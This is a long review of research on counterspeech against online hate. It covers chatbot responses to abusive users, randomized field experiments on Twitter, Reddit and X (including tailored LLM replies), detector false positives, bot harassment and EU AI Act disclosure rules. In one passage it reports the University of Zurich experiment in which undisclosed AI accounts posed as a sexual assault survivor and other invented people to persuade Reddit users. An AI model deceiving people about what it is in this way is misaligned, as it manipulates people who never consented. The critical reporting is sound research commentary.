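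Some evidence suggests that people don't simply copy each other's tone. In Yu and colleagues' study of 38,041 Reddit replies, when two users exchanged several comments, often one stayed friendly while the other was abusive. Friendly comments were also more common than abusive ones in these longer exchanges. Friendliness may have calmed people down, or exchanges that turned abusive may have ended sooner. The same study found that people who received both abusive and friendly comments were more likely to respond to the abusive ones. An insult may therefore prolong an argument even when the reply to it isn't abusive.

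Finally, a reply can draw attention to the original post. If a platform promotes posts that get many comments, each objection brings more readers, and some of them will join the hateful side. Hostility would then rise even if the recipient never responded. Hickey and colleagues cite a field experiment in which toxic content increased engagement, which gives platforms a financial reason to promote it. The experiment covered toxic content in general, so it doesn't show that answering a hateful post makes it more visible. In Yu and colleagues' data, at least 47% of replies received no further comment, so extra attention is far from certain.

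### Chatbots facing hostile users

The Reddit studies above all concern ordinary users' replies. The best live evidence about a machine's replies comes from people who were abusing the machine itself. For *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) built a chatbot for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. When a user said something offensive, the bot gave one of several kinds of scripted answer and used the same kind for the rest of the conversation. The researchers measured how often users were offensive again in 13,276 such conversations from the summer of 2020.

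| Bot's answer | Example | Offended again |
|---|---|---|
| Asks why | "Why did you say that?" | 95% |
| Declines | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 92% |
| Rebukes, then changes the subject | "I don't think we should be talking about that." | 47% |
| Declines, then changes the subject | "I'd rather not talk about that. So, who's your favorite musician?" | 47% |
| Sympathises, then changes the subject | "Sorry to disappoint." | 43% |

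Changing the subject roughly halved the rate of further abuse. When the bot did so, a rebuke led to no more abuse than a polite refusal, which counts against the idea that any criticism provokes people. Asking users why they had made the remark led to further abuse about three percentage points more often than declining to engage. The question may have been meant to encourage reflection, but it also invited users to repeat themselves.

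These results may not carry over to counterspeech. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual, there was no audience, and users may care less about losing face to a machine. Every user also got an answer, so the experiment compares replies with each other and can't show whether any reply was worse than none. A bot that answered "Immigrants are leeches" with a question about music would calm the conversation but fail to defend the people under attack. Li and colleagues warn that users who never hear an objection may conclude that their abuse is acceptable.

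Researchers studying longer arguments about hate have mostly relied on invented dialogues. For *CATCH-ME if you RAG*, Bonaldi, Martone and Guerini (2026) worked with 23 fact-checkers and staff of anti-hate organisations to produce 2,015 conversations in five languages, partly with language models. Each conversation starts with a hateful message and ends with counterspeech, so the last reply never gets an answer. A model or an expert invented the hater's other lines. The conversations are useful for teaching a model to argue over several turns, but they don't show how a real recipient would react.

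Language models are also unconvincing when they play the hater. When Bonaldi and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to write the hater's lines one at a time, it often refused, so they had to fine-tune another model for the part. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), language models argued with each other about derogatory terms in Bangla in 3,110 dialogues of 16 turns each. Escalation averaged only 1.04 out of 5, and fewer than one dialogue in 200 ended without a resolution. The model cast as the aggressor made the first move towards peace in 87% of the dialogues, and its opponent in the other 13%.

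Real aggressors are harder to calm than simulated ones like this, as the hateful returns in ReEco show. A developer who tested a counterspeech bot against such a simulated hater would probably overestimate how well the bot calms people down.

The parking disputes that Tantucci and Culpeper gave ChatGPT avoid this problem because the aggressors were real. ChatGPT often replaced open insults with sarcasm or insinuation, which the impoliteness score didn't count. But the next human line was already recorded, whatever ChatGPT wrote, so the study could measure how a model responds to hostility but not whether its response would have made anybody angrier.

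## Effects on what the recipient posts afterwards

A reply backfires if the recipient behaves worse afterwards than they would have without it. To test for this, researchers have to follow the recipient's account beyond the thread for days or weeks, because someone who swears at a counterspeaker may still delete the hateful post that evening, and someone who doesn't respond may post something worse elsewhere.

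Comparing the same people before and after a reply can make a useless reply look effective. Researchers find recipients by searching for hateful posts, so they tend to catch people on bad days, and many of those people would calm down anyway. Rogers, in *Automatically Generating Counter-Speech*, describes a 2021 study that added a comparison group. A bot posing as a man answered aggressive comments in two Reddit communities. Users there became less aggressive, while users of other communities hardly changed. But the communities may have differed in other ways, for example if moderators became stricter in some of them. The matched German tweets that Lasser and colleagues analysed have a similar weakness, because researchers can match only on things they have measured.

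Random assignment avoids this problem. Researchers collect people who have just posted hate, let chance decide who gets a reply, and compare the groups afterwards. Most of the experiments below estimate the effect with an equation of this kind:

y = α + θt + βx + ε

Here y is the outcome for one person, such as their number of hateful posts, and θ is the effect of the reply on it. t is 1 if the person got the reply and 0 if they didn't, x stands for things known beforehand, such as earlier hateful posts, and ε is everything else. If y counts hateful posts, a positive θ means the reply backfired, but only if the people with t = 0 received no reply. If they received a different reply, a positive θ means only that the reply being tested did worse than that one.

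### What an experiment can count

Deletion of the original post is the simplest outcome to record, but it is rare. Only 5% to 7% of people in the control groups of two experiments on Twitter (now X) deleted their posts. Their motives are unknown and could include regret, fear of an employer or a wish to end an argument.

Later hateful posts matter more, but a few people write a large share of them, which makes averages unstable. In the control group of a Reddit experiment described in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026), users posted an average of 1.14 insults in a week, and one user posted 192. A person who posts less of everything will also post less hate, so researchers need to check total activity too.

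The third common outcome is the average toxicity score of a person's later posts. It can pick up changes too mild to count as hate, but it has all the weaknesses of the classifier that produces the scores. None of the three outcomes measures what people believe.

Some accounts also disappear during an experiment. If a reply enraged people and the platform suspended the worst of them, the accounts left in the data would look calm. Researchers therefore check whether each group lost a similar share of its accounts.

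### Who sends the reply

An early experiment on Twitter kept the message the same and changed the sender. In 2015, for *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2016), Munger selected 242 users who had aimed an anti-Black slur at somebody and regularly used offensive language. The sample was meant to contain only white men, but many of the accounts were anonymous. Everyone outside the control group got a reply saying that "there are real people who are hurt" by such harassment. The sending account had a cartoon avatar of a white or Black man, and either up to ten followers or more than 500, which Munger had bought.

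The reply had a significant effect only when it came from a white man with many followers. Over the first week, people who received that version used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group. Over a month the difference was 0.11 a day, and after two months it was no longer significant.

One version of the reply may have backfired. Among the 84 users who showed their real name or face, those who heard from a Black man with few followers used the slur 0.28 more times a day in the first week than the control group, which received no reply. This could easily be luck, because each of the five groups had only about 17 of these users and Munger had predicted that identifiable users would respond better than anonymous ones. If the effect is real, the same polite sentence reduced abuse when one account sent it and increased abuse when another did, and checking the wording would not have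 revealed the difference.

Celebrities have far more standing than any of Munger's invented accounts. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) studied 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had posted, shared or liked ethnic hate at least twice. For 20 weeks, about half could receive adverts with a 42-second video of Nigerian celebrities giving a prosocial message. The adverts weren't replies, so nobody was publicly rebuked.

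Hateful posts and reposts fell by 2.5% in the group chosen to receive the videos (p = 0.032). Fewer than half of that group received one, and the estimated reduction among those who did was 5.5%. About three quarters of the reduction persisted over the following four months. However, total posting fell by 4.6%, so the drop in hate may only reflect less posting overall. The effect was clear only among people who had posted a relatively small share of hate beforehand.

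Jahani and colleagues didn't test the same video with unknown speakers, so they don't know how much the speakers' fame contributed. Their results suggest another way to reduce hate, which is to reach the people who spread it. They looked at 400 outside accounts whose posts the participants had often shared. For each additional percentage point of an account's audience that was assigned to the videos, participants shared 2.9% fewer of its hateful posts (p = 0.019).

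It took more than 73,000 people to detect a change of 2.5% in this experiment. Experiments on replies usually have a few hundred people in each group, so they could easily miss an effect that small, whether good or bad.

### What the reply says

Two experiments by overlapping teams in Zurich kept the sender neutral and varied the message. One, *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021), ran in the winter of 2020–21 with 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets. Some received an appeal to empathy, such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this." Others received a warning that their friends and family could see the tweet, and others a picture of an animal with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting". The control group received nothing.

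Over four weeks, people who received the appeal to empathy posted 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets than the control group. They were also 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet. Warnings and humour had no significant effect.

The evidence for empathy is weaker than it appears from these figures. Testing many outcomes makes it more likely that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by chance, so Hangartner and colleagues also published p-values corrected for their six outcomes. The p-value for deletion rose from 0.009 to 0.053, and the one for xenophobic tweets from 0.056 to 0.112. Neither result is significant after correction, though a joint test of four outcomes was (p = 0.017). People in the empathy group also sent about 92 fewer tweets in total, so they may have posted less hate because they posted less overall.

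Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, followed this up a year later with 2,102 users, most of them probably American. They compared three ways of getting the recipient to consider the target:

- imagining what it would be like to belong to the group and read the tweet;
- remembering the last time somebody attacked them on Twitter;
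- hearing that such tweets had hurt a friend or colleague of the person replying.

A fourth message only expressed disapproval. In the control group, 5.1% of people deleted their tweet, compared with 6.6% of those who received the disapproval message and 8.7% of those who received one of the other three. The difference between 5.1% and 8.7% remained significant after correction (p = 0.012). This is the best-supported effect of a reply on its recipient in these experiments, though only about one more person in 28 deleted a tweet.

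Evidence about later behaviour was much less clear. Xenophobic tweets made up 0.6% of later tweets in the control group and 0.3% in the groups asked to consider the target, but chance could easily produce a difference this large (p = 0.178). The original tweets also received fewer likes after these replies, an average of 0.9 instead of 2.0. This may be weak evidence about bystanders, since a deleted tweet counted as having no likes.

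Of the recipients' 418 answers to the counterspeech, 13 were apologetic, 225 were neutral, and 180 repeated the hate or attacked the account that had replied. Someone reading those threads would probably have concluded that counterspeech was making things worse, even though it had increased deletions.

Hemphill and colleagues used a system that was closer to automatic, although people had written all of its replies. Between November 2019 and April 2020, a classifier searched Reddit for personal insults, and a bot replied to 2,955 of the users who had posted them. The bot chose each reply at random from 35 based on seven strategies, which included memes, apologies and appreciation ("We appreciate your opinions, but not your aggressive language").

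The paper's detailed results don't support its summary's positive conclusion that automated replies can effectively reduce insults and that appreciation worked best. In the following week, people who got a reply were just as likely to insult somebody again as those who didn't. The average number of insults was slightly higher in all seven treated groups (1.17 to 1.28) than in the control group (1.14). The results for appreciation depended on the measure and on how often the person had insulted people before.

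In a model that took earlier behaviour into account, replies were followed by fewer insults from frequent offenders and more from occasional ones. Based on the model's coefficients, the dividing line between the two groups was insults in just under 5% of a person's comments. Hemphill and colleagues conclude that there was no clear backlash, but the increase among occasional offenders, estimated at about 6% at most, may be a sign of one.

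False alarms might explain it. In a test set where half the comments were insults, 12% of the comments the classifier flagged were harmless. The share would probably be higher on Reddit as a whole, where insults are less common. People who rarely insult anyone are the most likely to be flagged by mistake, and they would have good reason to resent the reply.

### Tailored and generic replies on X

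Human-written replies like these are generic, with the same sentence sent to many people. A language model can tailor a reply to each post. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) tested whether tailored replies help. In June and July 2024, they searched X for terms such as slurs and names of religious groups, and checked by hand which posts were hateful. After exclusions, the analysis included 2,664 users.

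The researchers randomly divided them into five groups. One received no reply. Two received generic messages, either an appeal to empathy or a warning about the consequences of posting hate, chosen from five versions of each. The other two received tailored appeals or warnings written by the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The researchers gave the model the post and asked for two or three short, respectful sentences of 30 to 40 words in total.

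The replies came from accounts that looked like those of ordinary people, which raises a separate ethical problem. The researchers told the recipients about the experiment afterwards. They measured the recipients' later behaviour over two weeks, using at most 100 posts per person. The table gives each group's average before statistical adjustment.

| Reply | Deleted the post | Later hateful posts | Change in toxicity |
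|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Generic empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Generic warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Bär and colleagues then adjusted for differences in the users' accounts and earlier behaviour. Generic warnings reduced later hateful posts by 1.03 compared with no reply (p = 0.022). People who received tailored warnings wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received generic warnings (p = 0.032). The change in toxicity was 2.8 percentage points higher with tailored empathy than with generic empathy (p = 0.048).

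The toxicity measure should be read with some caution because it is a relative change. A rise in someone's average score from 0.05 to 0.10 counts as a 100% increase, while a rise from 0.40 to 0.45 counts as 12.5%. A few people who started with very low scores can therefore have a large influence on a group's average. This may be one reason the gap between the two kinds of empathy shrank from 6.8 points to 2.8 after adjustment.

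### Did the tailored replies backfire?

The two results against tailored replies come from comparisons with generic replies, so they can't show that tailored replies were worse than no reply. Compared with no reply, neither kind of tailored reply had a significant effect on later hateful posts or toxicity, and the adjusted estimates for hateful posts were slightly favourable for both. Generic warnings prevented about one hateful post per person. Tailored warnings prevented 0.84 fewer, or roughly 0.2 per person, so on these figures they were less useful than generic warnings but not harmful.

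This doesn't rule out harm. The p-value for generic warnings implies a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.9 hateful posts. If the margin was similar for tailored warnings, the true effect could range from about 1.1 fewer hateful posts to 0.7 more. The experiment split its sample into five groups of about 530 people, so it could have missed modest benefits or harms. Bär and colleagues, however, doubt that it was too small to detect benefits, since it was larger than earlier experiments.

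It isn't certain that tailored replies were worse than generic ones either. The researchers compared the two on three outcomes for each strategy, which makes six tests. A simple correction for multiple tests divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, giving about 0.008, and the p-values of 0.032 and 0.048 are both well above that. Both results would also fail the milder correction that the Zurich experiments used.

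Still, if tailoring made no difference and the tests were independent, two of the six p-values would fall below 0.05 only about 3% of the time. The tests aren't independent, because the same people contributed to all three outcomes, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. A real disadvantage for tailored replies is therefore plausible but unproven.

The result for warnings also changed when a further analysis let the effect differ for subscribers to X Premium, the platform's paid service. Tailored and generic warnings no longer differed significantly (p = 0.107). In such a model, that p-value applies only to non-subscribers, so it weakens the original result less than it would if it covered all users.

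The benefit of generic warnings, at p = 0.022, does not meet the same standard. Bär and colleagues made twelve comparisons with the control group, so the simple correction sets a significance threshold of about 0.004. Hangartner and colleagues had also found no significant effect of warnings, so it would be premature for a platform to start sending them on this evidence.

Tailored replies did significantly worse than no reply only on deletion, and that was before any correction. People who received tailored empathy were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post (p = 0.035). If the groups were equal in size, about 20 people deleted their posts after tailored empathy, compared with 38 with no reply. Generic empathetic replies written by people reduced deletion almost as much (2.6 points, p = 0.055), so neither tailoring nor machine writing is likely to be the main cause.

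Empathetic replies had increased deletion in both earlier Twitter experiments, and the generic messages were modelled on those of Hangartner and colleagues. Bär and colleagues suggest that X had since become more hostile, so people had less to fear from posting hate. A reply might also make a post feel worth keeping because it shows that somebody noticed. The experiment didn't test either explanation. Premium subscribers, whose posts X promotes, responded worse to empathy than other users on some measures. For toxicity, they responded worse to both generic and tailored empathy, so this effect, too, isn't specific to generated replies.

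Other writers have simplified these results in opposite directions. Rogers reports that generated counterspeech was associated with an increase in hateful posts, but the average was only 0.09 above the control group's after tailored warnings and 0.89 below it after tailored empathy. Jahani and colleagues cite the same experiment among those showing that replies can reduce hateful expression, though it showed this only for generic warnings.

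### Why tailored replies might do worse

The researchers checked by hand that each message had an appropriate tone, so abusive wording can't explain the results. They also surveyed 500 people, who were as likely to recognise a warning written by the model as one written by a person. The failure of the tailored warnings therefore can't be explained by readers not recognising them as warnings.

Bär and colleagues suggest that recipients recognised the text as machine-written and felt deceived or resisted its advice. They cite earlier research in which people reacted badly to empathy from a machine and were more likely to recognise generated text when it was tailored. Obermaier and colleagues likewise warn that generated counterspeech may seem impersonal, manipulative or inauthentic. The explanation is reasonable, but Bär and colleagues didn't measure whether recipients thought a machine had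 written to them.

Its design also can't separate the effect of machine writing from the effect of tailoring, because people wrote all the generic messages and the model wrote all the tailored ones. Researchers would have to add tailored replies written by people and generic replies written by a model. Tailored replies from people should do well if the problem is that recipients recognise a machine, but they should also do badly if recipients dislike a stranger analysing their post.

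Another possible explanation, judging by the published examples, is that some tailored replies were poor. One post asked why Muslims in a community "hate Christians so much". The model's reply began, "I understand that you may feel frustrated by perceived lack of support". Song and colleagues found that an older model's replies also tended to sympathise with the attacker. Another post called an investor a parasite, and the reply warned the poster of "potential legal repercussions". The poster probably knew this was an empty threat. A generic message says less, so it is less likely to contain such mistakes.

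The warnings were also less tailored than their name implies. All three published examples mention damage to the recipient's professional reputation, which the prompt's reference to personal and professional consequences had encouraged. Recipients may have received the stock phrases of a generic message and a lecture about their choice of words.

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* supports the opposite view of tailoring. But its raters read replies to other users' comments, so it shows how tailored replies look to bystanders rather than how they affect recipients.

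*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment on Reddit, bears on the idea that recognising a machine makes people behave worse. The researchers worked with the moderators of seven large communities between August 2023 and April 2024. They invited users whose toxic comments had been removed to talk privately with a chatbot, and told them it was a chatbot. Some of those who agreed never got a conversation and served as the control group. The others talked to bots based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which tried approaches such as telling stories, citing the community's rules or encouraging reflection.

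Among the 893 participants, the conversations had no significant effect on any of six outcomes over the following month, including average toxicity, the share of toxic comments and whether moderators removed further comments. People knew they were talking to a machine and their behaviour didn't measurably get worse, which counts somewhat against the explanation Bär and colleagues prefer. It is not a direct test, though, because only about 12% of those invited took part, and people who dislike chatbots probably declined. Being approached by an openly identified chatbot also differs from discovering that a supposed person is a chatbot.

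Again, what people said to the bots didn't reliably predict what they did afterwards. About a fifth of participants reflected on their behaviour, and some promised to change, but those who had reflective conversations didn't improve measurably more than the rest. They may have intended to change and failed. Users who had been more toxic beforehand were also more likely to have hostile conversations, so the friendlier conversations tended to be with people who had less to change.

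The first bots opened by asking about the removed comment, and 29% of those conversations included hostility, while 12% included reflection. Later bots opened with a general question about online behaviour and had a more casual tone. Hostility then fell to 11% and reflection rose to 34%. The invitation and the instructions changed at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to either change alone. The result is still consistent with people becoming defensive when a machine analyses something they have just written, as a tailored public reply does.

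As of December 2026, no published field experiment appears to have repeated the comparison between tailored and generic replies with a newer model. The two Reddit papers came out in 2026 but report older experiments, one with human-written replies and the other with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Llama 3 dates from spring 2024 and is now several generations behind the best models. Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and noticed no difference in quality, but GPT-4 is even older.

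A current model would probably make fewer empty threats and misread fewer posts, and its writing may be harder to recognise as machine-written. That should help if the tailored replies failed because they were clumsy or sounded artificial, but much less if recipients resent a stranger correcting them in public, however well the correction fits.

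## When automated replies become harassment

In most of the field experiments, each recipient got one reply. A system that runs all year can send the same person hundreds, and checking that each one is polite is then no longer enough. Harassment depends on the pattern of contact as well as the wording. Four features matter:

- repetition, when the same sender keeps coming back;
- volume, when many messages arrive in a short time, whoever sends them;
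- singling out, when the messages pursue one particular person;
- unwantedness, when that person has shown that the contact is unwelcome, for example by blocking the sender.

Replies amount to harassment if they target someone who doesn't want them and are sent either repeatedly or in large numbers. A single reply can be abusive or threatening, but it doesn't meet this definition.

Suppose a woman writes in a neighbourhood group that a planned mosque has too few parking spaces. A detector flags the post, and within an hour forty accounts reply, "Your Muslim neighbours may read this. Please think how it feels." Anybody could send that reply once without doing much wrong. When forty arrive, she sees that a crowd has judged her a bigot, and the polite wording doesn't help her if she blocks ten accounts and ten more appear.

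A reply isn't harassment just because it is unwanted. Hardly anyone who posts hate wants to be contradicted, so by that standard nearly all counterspeech would be harassment. No particular number of replies marks the limit either, because volume has to be judged against a person's audience, and four hundred objections to a minister's speech are ordinary politics.

### Answering the wrong person

Suppose 1% of a platform's million posts are hateful. A detector finds 95% of those 10,000 posts and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. A bot that answers every flagged post will send 9,500 replies to hateful posts and 9,900 to other posts, so just over half of its replies will go to people who posted no hate.

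The reason is that harmless posts outnumber hateful ones by 99 to 1. Let p be the share of posts that are hateful, s the share of hateful posts that the detector finds, and f the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags. The share of replies that go to the right person is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The table keeps s at 95% and changes the other two numbers.

| Hateful posts | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Correct replies per million posts | Wrong replies per million posts | Share correct |
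|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |

Tests on balanced data, where about half the posts are hateful, therefore make a detector look safer than it is. *Tending to the Digital Commons* (Bethencourt, Connors and Schirch, 2025) reports that the BiCapsHate detector classifies up to 94% of posts correctly on such data. If it misclassified 6% of hateful posts and 6% of non-hateful ones, a bot using it on the platform above would send 9,400 replies to hateful posts and 59,400 to non-hateful ones.

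The share of hateful posts varies a lot from place to place. Obermaier and colleagues cite studies in which 8.6% to 10% of news comments in the United States and Germany were uncivil and a smaller share were hateful. A bot that monitored only a few hostile forums would send a smaller share of its replies to the wrong people than one that monitored a whole platform. However, harmless posts in hostile forums may be harder to classify. In the Turkish test of sarcasm, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 26% of harmless literal entries.

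An operator can also make the detector stricter. If it found only 60% of the hateful posts but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, the bot would send 6,000 correct replies and 990 wrong ones. The stricter setting would leave 3,500 more hateful posts unanswered, but people can still answer those. A false public accusation does new harm, so the bot should not reply when the detector's confidence is low.

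### Whom detectors flag by mistake

One mistaken reply is a nuisance rather than harassment. But detectors misclassify some people's posts more often than others', so the same people can get mistaken replies repeatedly.

Bias against speakers of minority dialects, such as African American English, is the best documented. Bethencourt and colleagues describe an attempt to correct it, in which researchers had GPT-3 rewrite tweets from that dialect into a whiter style before the detector scored them. This worked in the laboratory, which suggests that the detector had been reacting to the dialect itself. The researchers advised against wider use, for technical and ethical reasons.

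Two people might each write 100 harmless posts a week. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of the first person's posts and 5% of the second's because of dialect, the bot will rebuke the first about once a week and the second about five times. Over a year, the second person would receive about 260 polite rebukes only because of the way they write. The 5% is an invented figure, but any lasting bias has this effect.

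People who reclaim slurs face a similar risk. A gay man who jokingly uses an anti-gay slur about himself could get a lecture on homophobia from a bot meant to defend him. Bethencourt and colleagues note that platforms' moderation departments are bad at recognising reclaimed speech. Automatic detectors probably have the same problem, because the meaning depends on who is speaking, which the post may not reveal.

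Detectors can also mistake a condemnation of abuse for abuse. Obermaier and colleagues give the example "no one should call you a slut", which a simple keyword filter would misread. Current language models should classify that sentence correctly, but many systems scan large numbers of posts with classifiers that are cheaper to run. The mistake is especially cruel when a target of abuse writes, "A man on the bus called me this today", and the bot tells them to choose kinder words.

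Even a bot without a classifier can mistakenly reply to people who are condemning abuse. During the pandemic, a Twitter bot called Respond2Racism answered tweets that used anti-Asian hashtags with a video about Asian frontline workers and the effects of hate. Bethencourt and colleagues don't report how often it erred, but a tweet that used one of those hashtags to condemn it would have matched the same rule.

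Better training data would reduce some of these errors. Developers often keep only the labels that most annotators agreed on. Obermaier and colleagues point out that the resulting detectors can miss subtle hate that the attacked minority understands best. Majority labels could also override a minority's view that its own slang is harmless.

### Answering one person too often

A bot can also harass people who did post hate. In Hemphill and colleagues' Reddit experiment, one user in the control group posted 192 insults in a week. A bot that answered every one would have replied about every 50 minutes, day and night.

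After one or two replies to the author, the bot could write to the targets instead, or leave the matter to moderators. Each insult may have had a different target, and each target may have wanted somebody to object. That is a reason to send all 192 replies, but they don't all have to address the author.

Wrongly flagged people can end up in the same position. Someone a bot has falsely accused of racism is likely to answer angrily, and the detector may flag that answer too. A bot with no limit on its replies would then rebuke the person again for being angry about the first mistake.

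Old posts are another source of repetition. A newly launched bot that searched a platform's archive could send somebody twenty replies in a day about things they wrote years ago. Another reason to leave old posts alone, according to the organisations consulted for *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), is that a reply can draw new attention to them.

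An operator can limit its bot to, say, one reply per person per day and make it stop when somebody blocks it, but this works only if there is one bot. If ten organisations each ran a bot with the same limit, a person could get 70 replies a week, and only the platform could see the total.

Dinkar and colleagues suggest that counterspeech may need to put quantity before quality during dogpiling, when many people attack one target at once. This makes sense if the extra replies support the target or are spread over many attackers, but if they all go to the most visible attacker, they create a second dogpile.

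### Use against opponents

An operator can turn a counterspeech bot into a tool for deliberate harassment just by changing what its detector looks for. A political party, for example, could have the bot flag criticism of its candidate and answer every critic with "Please consider the harm that spreading this does." A filter for abusive tone would let these replies through.

Obermaier and colleagues warn that authoritarian governments could use hate speech detectors to watch dissidents, and that attackers could use language models to flood counterspeakers with abuse. They also warn of "censorship by noise", in which so many messages arrive that people can no longer follow a conversation, even though nobody has deleted it. Enough sincere counterspeech could have the same effect.

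Content creators have similar fears. Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who post on Chinese social media for *Empowering Creators in the Fight Against Online Hate*. Some worried that others would use automatic counterspeech bots for coordinated attacks. One had already received masses of negative comments that seemed to come from paid trolls or bots. Neither work documents a case of someone using a counterspeech system against opponents. If someone did, they would want the harassment, so safeguards they could switch off would be useless, and the platform would have to set the limits.

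### Hidden bots and personal histories

A person who receives forty replies from ordinary-looking accounts can't tell whether forty people object or one operator does. If the replies come from one account labeled as a bot, the person can block it and knows whom to complain to. Hiding the automation therefore makes a large number of replies more intimidating and harder to stop. Such concealment isn't unusual in research. Bär and colleagues, for example, also posted replies on X from accounts that looked like ordinary people's.

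The best-known dispute about concealed AI replies concerns r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025 it emerged that University of Zurich researchers had secretly run AI accounts there. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts posed as, among others, a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Vice's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit* adds that a separate bot scanned users' profiles to help tailor the replies.

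The accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months. The Decoder reports that they received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that have changed or seriously challenged their view. That is one delta for every 13 comments. Some users may have given a delta because they believed they were hearing from a real survivor, so a bot that didn't pose as one might have earned fewer.

The researchers said they had ethics approval and that the benefits outweighed the risks. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", and Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Reddit banned the accounts and considered legal action. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*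 (2025) reports that the university announced an investigation and that the researchers decided not to publish their results.

The moderators also disputed that the deception had been necessary. In a statement covered by Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on people who hadn't consented.

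The Zurich experiment tested persuasion, not counterspeech. The users hadn't posted hate and had asked for opposing arguments, and the volume was low, at about 15 comments a day across the whole forum. They still objected to getting those arguments from undisclosed bots with invented life stories. Someone who has just abused a stranger may have less right to complain about a concealed bot. But the 9,900 people in the earlier calculation who posted no hate and didn't ask for an argument have every right to complain.

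Profiling the recipient makes a reply more personal and can make it frightening. Some of Cima and colleagues' prompts gave the model ten of the recipient's past comments. A bot might then write, "You said in March that your son was in hospital. How would you feel if somebody wrote this about him?" The wording is gentle, but the recipient learns that a stranger has been reading their old posts. Huang and colleagues list mentioning details from a commenter's profile among the harshest replies that creators had used, alongside calling the commenter a clown.

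Some knowledge of a person's history is still useful. The organisations in Dinkar and colleagues' study wanted to know whether the person often posted abuse, how many followers they had and how well they seemed to know the target. A system can use these facts to decide whether to reply and leave them out of the reply itself. But it would still have to collect information about everyone it flags, including people it flags by mistake.

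### Disclosure rules

In the European Union, a bot that passes itself off as a person is now likely to break the law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list two exceptions, one for cases where the use of AI is obvious and one for systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime and similar purposes.

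An organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use and runs it under its own name counts as a provider. A charity with a fully automatic counterspeech bot would therefore probably have to say in the bot's first reply to each person that it is automated. The rule also covers providers based elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU.

Article 50 contains two other duties that may matter for counterspeech:

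- Providers must put a machine-readable mark in generated text. Systems that were on the market before August have had to comply since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The mark helps software detect the text, so an ordinary reader may never notice it.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish text that informs the public on matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A factual reply about migrants and tax might fall under this rule.

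The exception for human review applies only to the second of these duties, so a bot must still identify itself even if a moderator checks its replies. It is less clear whether disclosure is required when someone drafts a reply with AI and posts it under their own name, because the recipient is arguably dealing with a person. Obermaier and colleagues leave open how much help from AI should require a label. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

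Article 50 deals with disclosure, so a clearly labelled bot could still send somebody 192 replies in a week. The Act also doesn't require platforms to label AI text that other people post, so the platforms' own rules matter a great deal. Individual communities can set rules stricter than the law. For example, r/changemyview forbids both automated accounts and undisclosed AI, so even a counterspeech bot labelled as automated would be banned there.

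### What NGOs, targets and creators want

Dinkar and colleagues held focus groups with five organisations that work against online gender-based violence. One group of young survivors all agreed that AI replies should be labelled. They also agreed that the bot shouldn't pose as a woman, because people would then be more likely to ignore it or play down what it said. Some thought abusers would listen to a male persona, while others wanted the bot to have no gender.

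Other participants questioned whether a bot should address the author of a post at all. Some charities have strict policies against engaging with perpetrators. One organisation suggested a reply that shuts down the perpetrator, offers help to the target and informs bystanders. Two said their tone would depend on the author's reach. They preferred sarcasm or shaming for someone with a large following, but would ask a young person at risk of radicalisation, "What if this was your sister?"

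Developers rarely have the information these choices require. Dinkar and colleagues reviewed 74 technical studies of counterspeech, and about 43% didn't mention which group the hate targeted. Existing datasets don't record an author's reach, so a model trained on them has no basis for choosing between shame and sympathy.

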